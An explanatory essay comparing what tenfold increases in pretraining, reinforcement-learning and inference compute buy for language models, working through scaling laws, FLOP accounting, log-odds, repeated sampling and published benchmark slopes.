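# What ten times more compute buys in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

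## What are the three kinds of compute, and how is a gain per tenfold increase measured?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers can improve its answers by using more compute at three points: during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of writing; during reinforcement learning (RL), when it attempts problems and training software rewards correct attempts; and during inference, when the finished model works on someone's question. Researchers have published performance curves for all three, and in each case, if ten times more compute produces some improvement, the next improvement of the same size takes ten times more again. People who plan or forecast AI development therefore measure compute in orders of magnitude, meaning tenfold increases. They want to know whether one order of magnitude improves performance about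 as much in pretraining as in RL or inference, and what each one costs.

### From next-word prediction to a reasoning model

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers that start out random. At each position in the training text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as the most compute-intensive stage of building a model and notes that it gives every token the same weight, whatever its quality. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Developers usually teach it to do so by fine-tuning it on questions paired with good answers.

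RL comes next, and it works best where a program can check the answer, such as a sum against its answer key or code against its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, gives a fairly full account of one such run. The company took the base model of its earlier DeepSeek-V3, skipped the fine-tuning, and trained a model called R1-Zero by RL alone. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a set of rules scored every answer for correctness and format. The training algorithm compared each score with the average for the same question, then made the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less so. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

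R1-Zero's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before the final answer, also grew steadily through training, although the reward did not depend on length. At about step 8,200 the researchers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and score jumped. A model trained with RL therefore normally uses more inference compute on each question, and a simple before-and-after comparison includes the effect of that extra compute in the measured gain from RL. This makes the return on RL harder to isolate than the returns on pretraining and inference.

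At inference, the model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network, so longer reasoning uses more compute. Users can also use more compute by running the model several times and choosing among the answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's reasoning model o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with a consensus among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts.

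### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule of thumb for estimating it. Running one token forward through a network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for N parameters. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a text of D tokens. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N.

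The 6ND rule is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, puts the true factor between 5 and 8 and takes 6 as its baseline. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, uses 6ND but labels the result "an estimate, not a measured total". An error of that size hardly matters when measuring the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) tested its scaling predictions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and the calculation uses only the active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens,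 so the model's pretraining compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 5.6 times Chinchilla's, or about three-quarters of an order of magnitude more.

Compute for RL takes more steps to count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of chess-playing language models, counts 2N FLOP for generating each token of an attempt, another 2N for running it through a reference copy of the model (which keeps the trained model from drifting too far), and 6N for the update, for a total of 10N per token. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers a step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. If we assume, for illustration, that they averaged 10,000 tokens, the run generated 53 billion tokens and used 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of the pretraining compute.

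The share is different when measured in chip time. DeepSeek-AI reports 101,000 processor-hours for R1-Zero, which is 3.8% of the 2.66 million it reports for pretraining V3. Longer answers alone would not explain the difference between the chip-time and FLOP shares, since they would have to average about 63,000 tokens, nearly twice the limit for most of the run. More likely, the processors performed fewer operations per hour during RL. Shen and colleagues warn that the same number of FLOPs takes different amounts of time in different stages, but they still count FLOPs because running time also depends on how well the engineers have set up the system.

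Inference is the simplest of the three. One answer of 10,000 tokens from a model with 37 billion active parameters takes 2 × 37 billion × 10,000, or 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About 4.4 billion such answers would use as much compute as the pretraining run.

The 2N rule underestimates the compute for long chains of thought, because the network also compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues reasonably dropped this term, since they worked mostly with texts of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, in a model whose internal layers are 4,096 numbers wide, the comparison adds 2% to the compute for a token at that length and 67% at 32,768 tokens. A chain of thought ten times as long therefore takes somewhat more than ten times the compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which compares reasoning with larger models at equal compute, accounts for this by adding up the compute token by token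 as the text grows.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Charts of these gains usually put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. OpenAI did so when it presented o1, for both RL and inference. A straight line on such a chart has the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

and b is the slope per tenfold increase, the number of points that each multiplication by ten adds. Suppose b is 10 points. Then going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the compute, reaching 60% takes a hundred times, and reaching 70% takes a thousand. Doubling the compute buys 3 points. Shen and colleagues fit exactly this line to their RL runs, as an approximation to an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, and they claim it only for the stretch well below that ceiling.

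Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, urges scepticism in reading these charts. Most people know logarithmic scales from the vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line represents exponential growth and makes it look less dramatic than it is. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line makes progress look better than it is, because inputs are growing exponentially to keep the output rising at a constant rate. Ord calls this pattern the signature of brute force. He cites a 2024 experiment, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved also followed nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line is weak evidence that a method does anything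 more sophisticated than make repeated attempts.

Ord would be more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher ceiling than by a curve that merely shifts to the left. Such a shift is useful because it reduces the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor, but the compute needed still grows exponentially as results improve. He also objects to comparing models at different levels of compute. When OpenAI's o3 beat o1 on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, o3's lower setting used over ten times as much inference compute as o1's low setting, and its higher setting used over a thousand times as much. Positions on the compute axis can also be unreliable. Ord (2025) later noted that the published cost estimate for o3's lower setting had risen from $20 to $200 per task. If every point in a series moves by the same factor, its slope stays the same, but a comparison with another model's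 series may no longer hold.

A LessWrong post in reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, accepts that performance rises with the logarithm of compute but doubts that this always matters. If a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could make no progress on, it might be worth the price despite the low return on extra compute. That seems right, but it concerns how useful a gain is, which benchmark points don't measure. Nor does each point represent the same amount of improvement.

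### Why the same improvement can look large or small

Accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. Over a wide enough range of compute, the curve is S-shaped, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. The usual way to straighten it is to convert accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy of 20% becomes −1.39, 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 1.39. Going from 20% to 80% adds 60 percentage points, or 2.77 units of log-odds. Going from 80% to 98.5% adds only 18.5 points but almost the same log-odds, 2.80 units. In both cases, the ratio of right to wrong answers grows about sixteenfold.

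An improvement of one unit looks like this from different starting points:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

R1-Zero's training record shows how the choice between percentage points and log-odds can change a comparison. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, the model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest grade and from about 78% to 95% on the grade below. In percentage points, the gains are about 35 and 17, which makes RL appear to have helped twice as much with the hardest problems. In log-odds, the gains are much closer, at about 2.0 and 1.7.

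Log-odds also have drawbacks. They magnify noise near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right to 99 adds 0.7 units. They are also calculated with 100% as the ceiling, so if a model's scores level off at, say, 85%, its log-odds will flatten there too. Shen and colleagues dealt with this problem by measuring slopes on puzzles of medium difficulty, since the stronger models were already near the top on the easy ones, which made their slopes too small. A comparison between two kinds of compute is safest when both curves cover the same range of scores on the same test, which published curves often don't.

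Scores also depend on what counts as solving a problem. Most published scores are pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt. DeepSeek-AI's researchers ran 64 attempts at each AIME problem and averaged them to make this figure less noisy. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 16 independent attempts 81% of the time, but a user who can't check the answers may not be able to tell which attempt was right.

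Forecasters often use a broader measure called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, effective compute grows tenfold in a little over two years without any new chips. It is much less clear how to include RL and inference in this measure.

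Tenfold increases are hard to compare partly because the amounts of compute behind them differ enormously. For the DeepSeek models, ten times the pretraining would take another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten times R1-Zero's RL, on the assumed answer length, would take about another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. A chain of thought ten times as long would add less than 10¹⁶ FLOP, but on every question, for as long as people use the model. If the gains were equal, RL would at first give far more gain per FLOP than pretraining. That advantage would shrink quickly, because after two tenfold increases RL would use more than half as much compute as the original pretraining. Whether the gains are close to equal depends on the slopes.

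## What does ten times more pretraining compute buy?

Pretraining has the longest published record of the three, and most of it concerns loss rather than test scores. Loss is the average of −ln(p) over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. At a loss of 2, the typical probability (the geometric mean) is e⁻², or about 14%.

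The usual scaling law for the loss is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will choose. The rest of the loss is reducible. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks: each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−α) and leaves E alone. Unlike on a log-linear curve, the absolute gains therefore get smaller with each tenfold increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that the law is a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes give different slopes.

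### Two exponents that seem to disagree

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the law without a floor (E = 0). Their exponent for compute was about 0.050. Since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, ten times more compute cuts the whole loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. They saw no sign of the line flattening, though they noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

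Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a floor along with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

They interpreted the 1.69 as the entropy of natural text. If a developer always divides the compute budget between N and D to minimize loss, then as compute grows, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Ten times more compute therefore removes 30% of the reducible loss.

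*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the original fitted formula didn't describe them well. This was partly due to rounding, and the original team confirmed that its fitting software had also stopped too early. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which imply a compute exponent of about 0.18 and a 34% cut in the reducible loss for ten times more compute.

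The exponents 0.18 and 0.05 apply to different quantities, so they can't be compared directly. The table uses the corrected fit for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the optimum that fit implies.

| Increase in compute (FLOP) | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | 2.93 | 2.55 | 13% |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 2.31 | 2.14 | 7% |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 2.03 | 1.96 | 4% |
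| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 1.91 | 1.88 | 2% |

The step from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, which the table leaves out, reduces the loss by 10%. So a constant 11% describes small runs fairly well, and Kaplan and colleagues had only small runs, the largest of which used about 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) makes the same comparison and finds that the two laws have similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP but diverge on either side. Current models are well above that range, where the floor makes up nearly all of the loss.

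Kaplan and colleagues also used the same training schedule for every model, which understated how well a model could do on less data. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that both should grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the training text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

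The bottom row of the table is the least reliable. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the reducible loss is only about 0.09. The corrected fit's estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, and the original fit put the floor 0.12 lower. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but becomes less accurate as it is extrapolated to larger budgets.

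Even if the numbers are right, they are a poor guide to how much better the model has become. The loss falls by only 0.07 per token on average, but over a document of 1,000 tokens that makes the true text about 10³⁰ times as probable as before. Whether a user would notice depends on which tokens became easier to predict.

### From loss to test scores

Test scores change less regularly with compute than the loss does, because the loss averages over every token, most of which have little to do with any particular test, while a benchmark marks each answer right or wrong. The probability of the right answer can rise steadily over several orders of magnitude of compute before it becomes the model's most probable answer.

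Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. The result also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured the loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on code.

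Some of this irregularity comes from comparing models with different training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models trained with equal compute on different data get different scores, so compute alone can't predict them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which even models with identical loss differed substantially on tests. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result that loss tracks capability when the pretraining data stays the same, even if model size, architecture and tokenizer change.

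The strongest case for predictability comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models on a consistent recipe, with up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped the loss altogether. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

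−ln(Q) = A / C^α

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scored zero. The exponent α differs between benchmarks. If α is 0.3, a value chosen here to keep the arithmetic easy, ten times the compute halves −ln(Q), which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model at 25% would go to 50%, then 71%, then 84% with each tenfold increase in compute. The first increase adds 25 points and the third adds 13, even though the formula is the same.

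The team fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict larger runs' scores on 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2 points, and the largest was 5.6, on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, was less accurate because the errors of the two stages compounded. However, the largest run used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, so the predictions were not tested across a full tenfold increase. Krajewski and colleagues also report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a coding test from runs with a thousandth of the compute, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

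These findings can be reconciled because the studies tested different conditions. Lourie and colleagues covered a wide range of tasks and several training corpora, while the Apple team chose 12 popular benchmarks, kept the training recipe fixed, and fitted only scores at least 5 points above chance. A developer planning its next model can roughly reproduce the Apple team's conditions, but an outsider comparing models from different companies can't, and so has no general figure for how many points ten times more pretraining compute adds.

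### What Microsoft and Meta have measured

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, shows how one laboratory uses these laws. Its base model has about a trillion parameters, activates 35 billion of them per token, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase. Before that run, the team built a "scaling ladder" of models that share the same design and range from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. In each experiment, the team trained several of these models at the same number of tokens per active parameter and fitted the law with a floor to their losses.

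The ladder lets the team express any change in the recipe as a multiple of compute. They use the fitted curve to estimate how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the new design's loss, then divide that by the compute the new design used. The result is the "efficiency gain". A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more compute. In one experiment, the team varied the number of experts, which are specialised blocks in the model. The model uses only a few of them for each token. Compared with 256 experts, the gain was about 1.19 with 512 and 1.35 with 1,024. It would take about eight improvements of 1.35, if their gains multiplied together, to match ten times the compute.

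The gain depends on whether it is measured in FLOPs or training time. One alternative layout had a gain of 1.03 in FLOPs but 0.82 in training time, because it ran less efficiently on the company's chips. The team scores its experiments by loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, with half the weight on coding. It avoids accuracy at this stage because small models often can't handle the multiple-choice format even when they have some of the knowledge, and trivial details such as line-break conventions can change a coding score.

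Microsoft AI also warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as compute grows, which is a reason for caution about a much larger claim from Meta. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), Meta says that after nine months of rebuilding its pretraining methods, it can match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", which would be an efficiency gain of more than 10 in Microsoft's terms. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of threefold a year, nine months of progress would give a gain of about 2.3, although Maverick was already an older model when the work began.

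Meta bases the figure on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models, and its announcement gives no exponent, compute totals or independent check. The comparison also depends on how efficient Maverick was. I think an efficiency gain is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Even if the figure is accurate, it means that the same performance takes less compute, not that performance improves faster as compute grows.

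### Did pretraining stall after 2024?

People who say pretraining has stalled can mean that each tenfold increase in compute now yields smaller gains, that developers have stopped making such increases, or that the gains have become harder to notice. Toby Ord makes a careful version of the pessimistic case in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum exchange about his essays. He thinks adding more chips to pretraining is "running out of steam" as a way to get practically useful capabilities, but he is neutral on whether the scaling laws will keep holding.

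There is little sign of a break in the slope. The law predicts smaller gains as compute grows, and in the table above the fall in loss shrinks from 13% to 2% while the exponent stays the same. Microsoft AI and Meta both still plan around fitted laws in 2026, which suggests that the laws hold for the models on their ladders, though it is weaker evidence about the largest runs anywhere.

A shortage of text is the better reason to expect a lower slope. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that had seen less than the whole corpus, so fresh text never ran out. Microsoft AI found that larger models scale worse on repetitive data, because they run out of new things to learn from it sooner. Ten times Microsoft AI's compute, divided between model size and data in the same proportions, would require about 95 trillion tokens. Ord likewise expects a shortage of high-quality text to reduce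 pretraining's share of compute.

Developers also give up some of the gain on purpose when they train a small model for longer than the optimum. The small model is cheaper to run, but its size limits how far the loss can fall. According to the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.053 if the model and the data both grew, and by 0.043 if only the data did. The next tenfold increase would lower it by a further 0.035 and 0.018, respectively. A company that keeps its models small to reduce inference costs would therefore get less improvement from extra pretraining compute, even if the scaling law held perfectly.

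Evidence on spending is thin because the companies with the largest runs seldom publish their compute. The main phase of Microsoft's run comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than twice DeepSeek-V3's total from 2024, but neither company was trying to set a record. Ord treats OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, as a case of a developer using ten times more pretraining compute. He thinks that developers then turned to reasoning because the first increases there were comparatively cheap, and that they will return to a mixture of pretraining, RL and inference once the returns are similar, with shares of 3:1:2 as an illustration. Meta seems to plan larger models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company describes Muse Spark as the first in a series in which each generation validates the last before Meta trains a bigger one.

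I think a shift of spending towards RL and inference is the most likely main explanation for 2025, but it would also have made pretraining gains harder to see. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can change test scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, so comparing two finished products can't isolate the larger base model's contribution. Ord adds that RL mainly improves skills that developers can check automatically and care enough to train, which are often the skills that benchmarks measure. A small improvement across many skills from pretraining would show up less clearly on the same tests. And when a company uses a better recipe to reach an old score with a tenth of the compute, as Meta says it can, the gain lowers the company's costs, and users may never see it.

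## What does ten times more inference compute buy?

The effect of inference compute is easier to measure than that of pretraining because developers can run the same test on one finished model at several compute budgets. They can spend more compute by letting the model reason for longer, choosing among many independent attempts, or having many copies exchange messages as they work on the task together, which is now often called a swarm. Performance improves at different rates with each method, and some of the gains depend on help that a user may not have.

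### Making one chain of thought longer

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to control how long a model reasons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 hard questions with worked reasoning written by a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They then controlled the length of the model's reasoning with a technique they call budget forcing. To cut the reasoning short, their software inserts the marker that ends it, followed by the words "Final Answer:", so that the model has to answer. To extend the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work and sometimes corrects it.

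The team varied the length of the model's reasoning on three benchmarks: the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions at PhD level. Accuracy rose with length on all three. On AIME, the model scored 50% when it stopped by itself and 57% when the software repeatedly overrode its attempts to stop, which brought the average length to 7,320 tokens. That 7-point gain is weak evidence, because it amounts to two problems. Accuracy had levelled off by the sixth override, and further overrides could send the model into repetitive loops. Two overrides left the MATH score at 93.0% and raised GPQA from 57.6% to 59.6%.

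The result depends on how researchers vary the length. Stating a token limit in the prompt didn't work, since the model couldn't count its own tokens. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model compensated by changing the number of tokens in each step. The team also tried sampling answers at random until one was under a length limit, and accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suspect that the model tends to write short answers when it is on the right track from the start, while long answers contain more mistakes and backtracking. Comparing a model's naturally long answers with its short ones therefore doesn't measure how much extra length improves accuracy.

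Muennighoff and colleagues summarise each method by its average gain per added token. This is a slope on a linear axis, so converting it to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens requires the individual data points.

### Measured slopes on harder tasks

The widest set of comparable measurements comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets far above those in most published tests. Each model worked in a loop, with tools where the task called for them, and could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. The team capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per step, so a larger budget allowed more steps rather than longer reasoning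 in each one. Once the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction.

In half of the runs, the software showed the model whether each submission was right. In the other half, it only confirmed receipt. Either way, the team counted a run as successful if any submission was right.

The five main benchmarks were FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria). The table shows the average gains as slopes, plus two slopes calculated from OpenAI's figures for o1. The log-odds slopes are approximate because they are calculated from average scores.

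| Models | Task | Range of compute | Points per tenfold increase | Log-odds per tenfold increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | AIME 2024, vote among attempts | 1 to 64 attempts | 5.0 | 0.30 | OpenAI |
| o1 | AIME 2024, answers re-ranked by a learned scorer | 1 to 1,000 attempts | 6.3 | 0.51 | OpenAI |
| Average of six | FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 to 10 million tokens | 11.7 | 0.48 | McFadyen and colleagues |
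| Average of six | Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 6.3 | 0.27 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Average of six | TerminalBench | 7.3 to 10 million tokens | 9.2 | 0.41 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Average of six | SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million tokens | 1.0 | 0.04 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Average of six | HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | 0.1 | – | McFadyen and colleagues |

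On the tasks that responded to extra compute, each tenfold increase raised the log-odds by roughly 0.3 to 0.5, multiplying the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 1.3 to 1.7. This is a small gain for ten times the compute. On the other two tasks, the gain was close to zero.

Several of these numbers are uncertain. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath has a reported spread of 11 points and comes from only 12 problems, so a single problem is worth 8 points. The TerminalBench slope is extrapolated from a budget increase of only 37%, which added 1.3 points. That is a respectable gain for so small an increase, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget, although McFadyen and colleagues take the 1.3 points as a sign that TerminalBench has little headroom. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points.

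The team also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested were still improving at that limit. The team counted a model as still improving if its score rose over the last doubling of the budget at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase. The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and allows up to 100 million tokens. Three of five models were still improving at the limit. Of the two that had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the much newer Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

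Averaging over models hides a trend on the capture-the-flag challenges, where newer models almost always had steeper slopes. The rank correlation between release date and slope was 0.94 on those challenges (1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly), 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam. The slope therefore depends on both the model and the task, and on some tasks, training a better model also makes each further tenfold increase in inference compute improve performance more.

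### Why repeated attempts give slow, steady gains

Repeated sampling is simple enough to work out mathematically. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance of failing every time, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. When p is 10%, the chance of failure is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. That is a very good return on ten times the compute, and nothing like the nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis that the researchers behind *Large Language Monkeys* found in 2024.

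The difference arises because a benchmark averages over problems of varied difficulty. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is below 10% for half the problems, below 1% for a quarter, and below 0.1% for an eighth. After k attempts, the model will probably have solved the problems for which this chance is well above 1/k, and very few of those for which it is well below. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold tenfold, and in this example only half of the remaining problems are above the new threshold.

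In symbols, the share of problems on which the chance is below x is x^0.3. Averaging (1 − p)^k over all the problems gives a failure rate of about 0.90 × k^(−0.3) when k is large. This is a power law, although the failure rate on every single problem falls exponentially. Here is the same average starting score with and without the variation in difficulty:

| Attempts per problem | Solved, if the chance is 23% on every problem | Solved, if the chances vary as described |
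|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 56% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

The exponent depends only on how common very hard problems are. If the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt with probability below x shrinks like x^b as x approaches zero, the failure rate after k attempts falls like k^(−b). A benchmark with many nearly impossible problems has a small b, so its failure rate falls slowly. Problems that the model has no chance of solving limit the success rate, however many attempts it makes.

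A slightly different mixture of problems produces a straight line. If the model's chances of solving each problem in one attempt are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 10,000 and 1, each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve about another quarter of the problems, so the score rises by about 25 points until few are left. The slope then depends on the selection of problems as much as on the model, and a benchmark's designers could change it by adding or removing hard questions.

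### Somebody has to recognise the right answer

A high pass@k is worth little without a way to pick out the right answer.

Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and 15% give the most common wrong answer, a vote over enough attempts will almost always succeed. If the figures are instead 10% and 30%, more attempts make the vote more likely to fail, even as pass@k approaches 100%. A voting curve therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

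A checker can go further, but it has to be very reliable on hard problems. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, then on a problem that the model solves in 1 attempt out of 100, it accepts right and wrong answers about equally often, and the first accepted answer is right about half the time. On a problem that the model solves in 1 attempt out of 1,000, the first accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. Making more attempts doesn't improve either figure. To benefit from ten times as many attempts on problems that the model solves a tenth as often, the user needs a checker that accepts wrong answers about a tenth as often.

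The AISI runs suggest how much the checker contributes. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit raised the score by 25 points when models got feedback on whether they were right, and by 9 points when they didn't. On FrontierMath, the gains were 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without. Even the lower figures are generous, because a right answer counted even if the model later abandoned it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working repair kept it. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

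This kind of feedback is realistic for code that comes with tests and for formal proofs that a program can verify, but much less so for medical opinions or legal arguments. The slopes above are probably too steep for such work.

### One long run or many short ones

A fixed compute budget can go to one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth each, and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where the team counted any score above 0.38 as a success, the average rose from 50% to 78%. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

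Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only when each run is long enough to make progress on the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs overtook one at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, that took at least 9 million tokens, because a run is wasted if it ends before the model has explored the problem. Newer models also gained less from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones, even with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer among the ten.

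In the s1 experiments, a vote among up to 64 attempts by the original Qwen model was never as accurate as the fine-tuned model reasoning at length. But the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how long the model can reason. When the researchers asked for up to 512 steps, the answers to 12 of the 30 AIME problems exceeded the window, and accuracy dropped sharply. To go beyond that limit, they used parallel methods. The best one used a separate model to score partial solutions and steer the search towards promising ones. It beat both plain voting and longer reasoning, although the token counts don't include the scoring model's compute.
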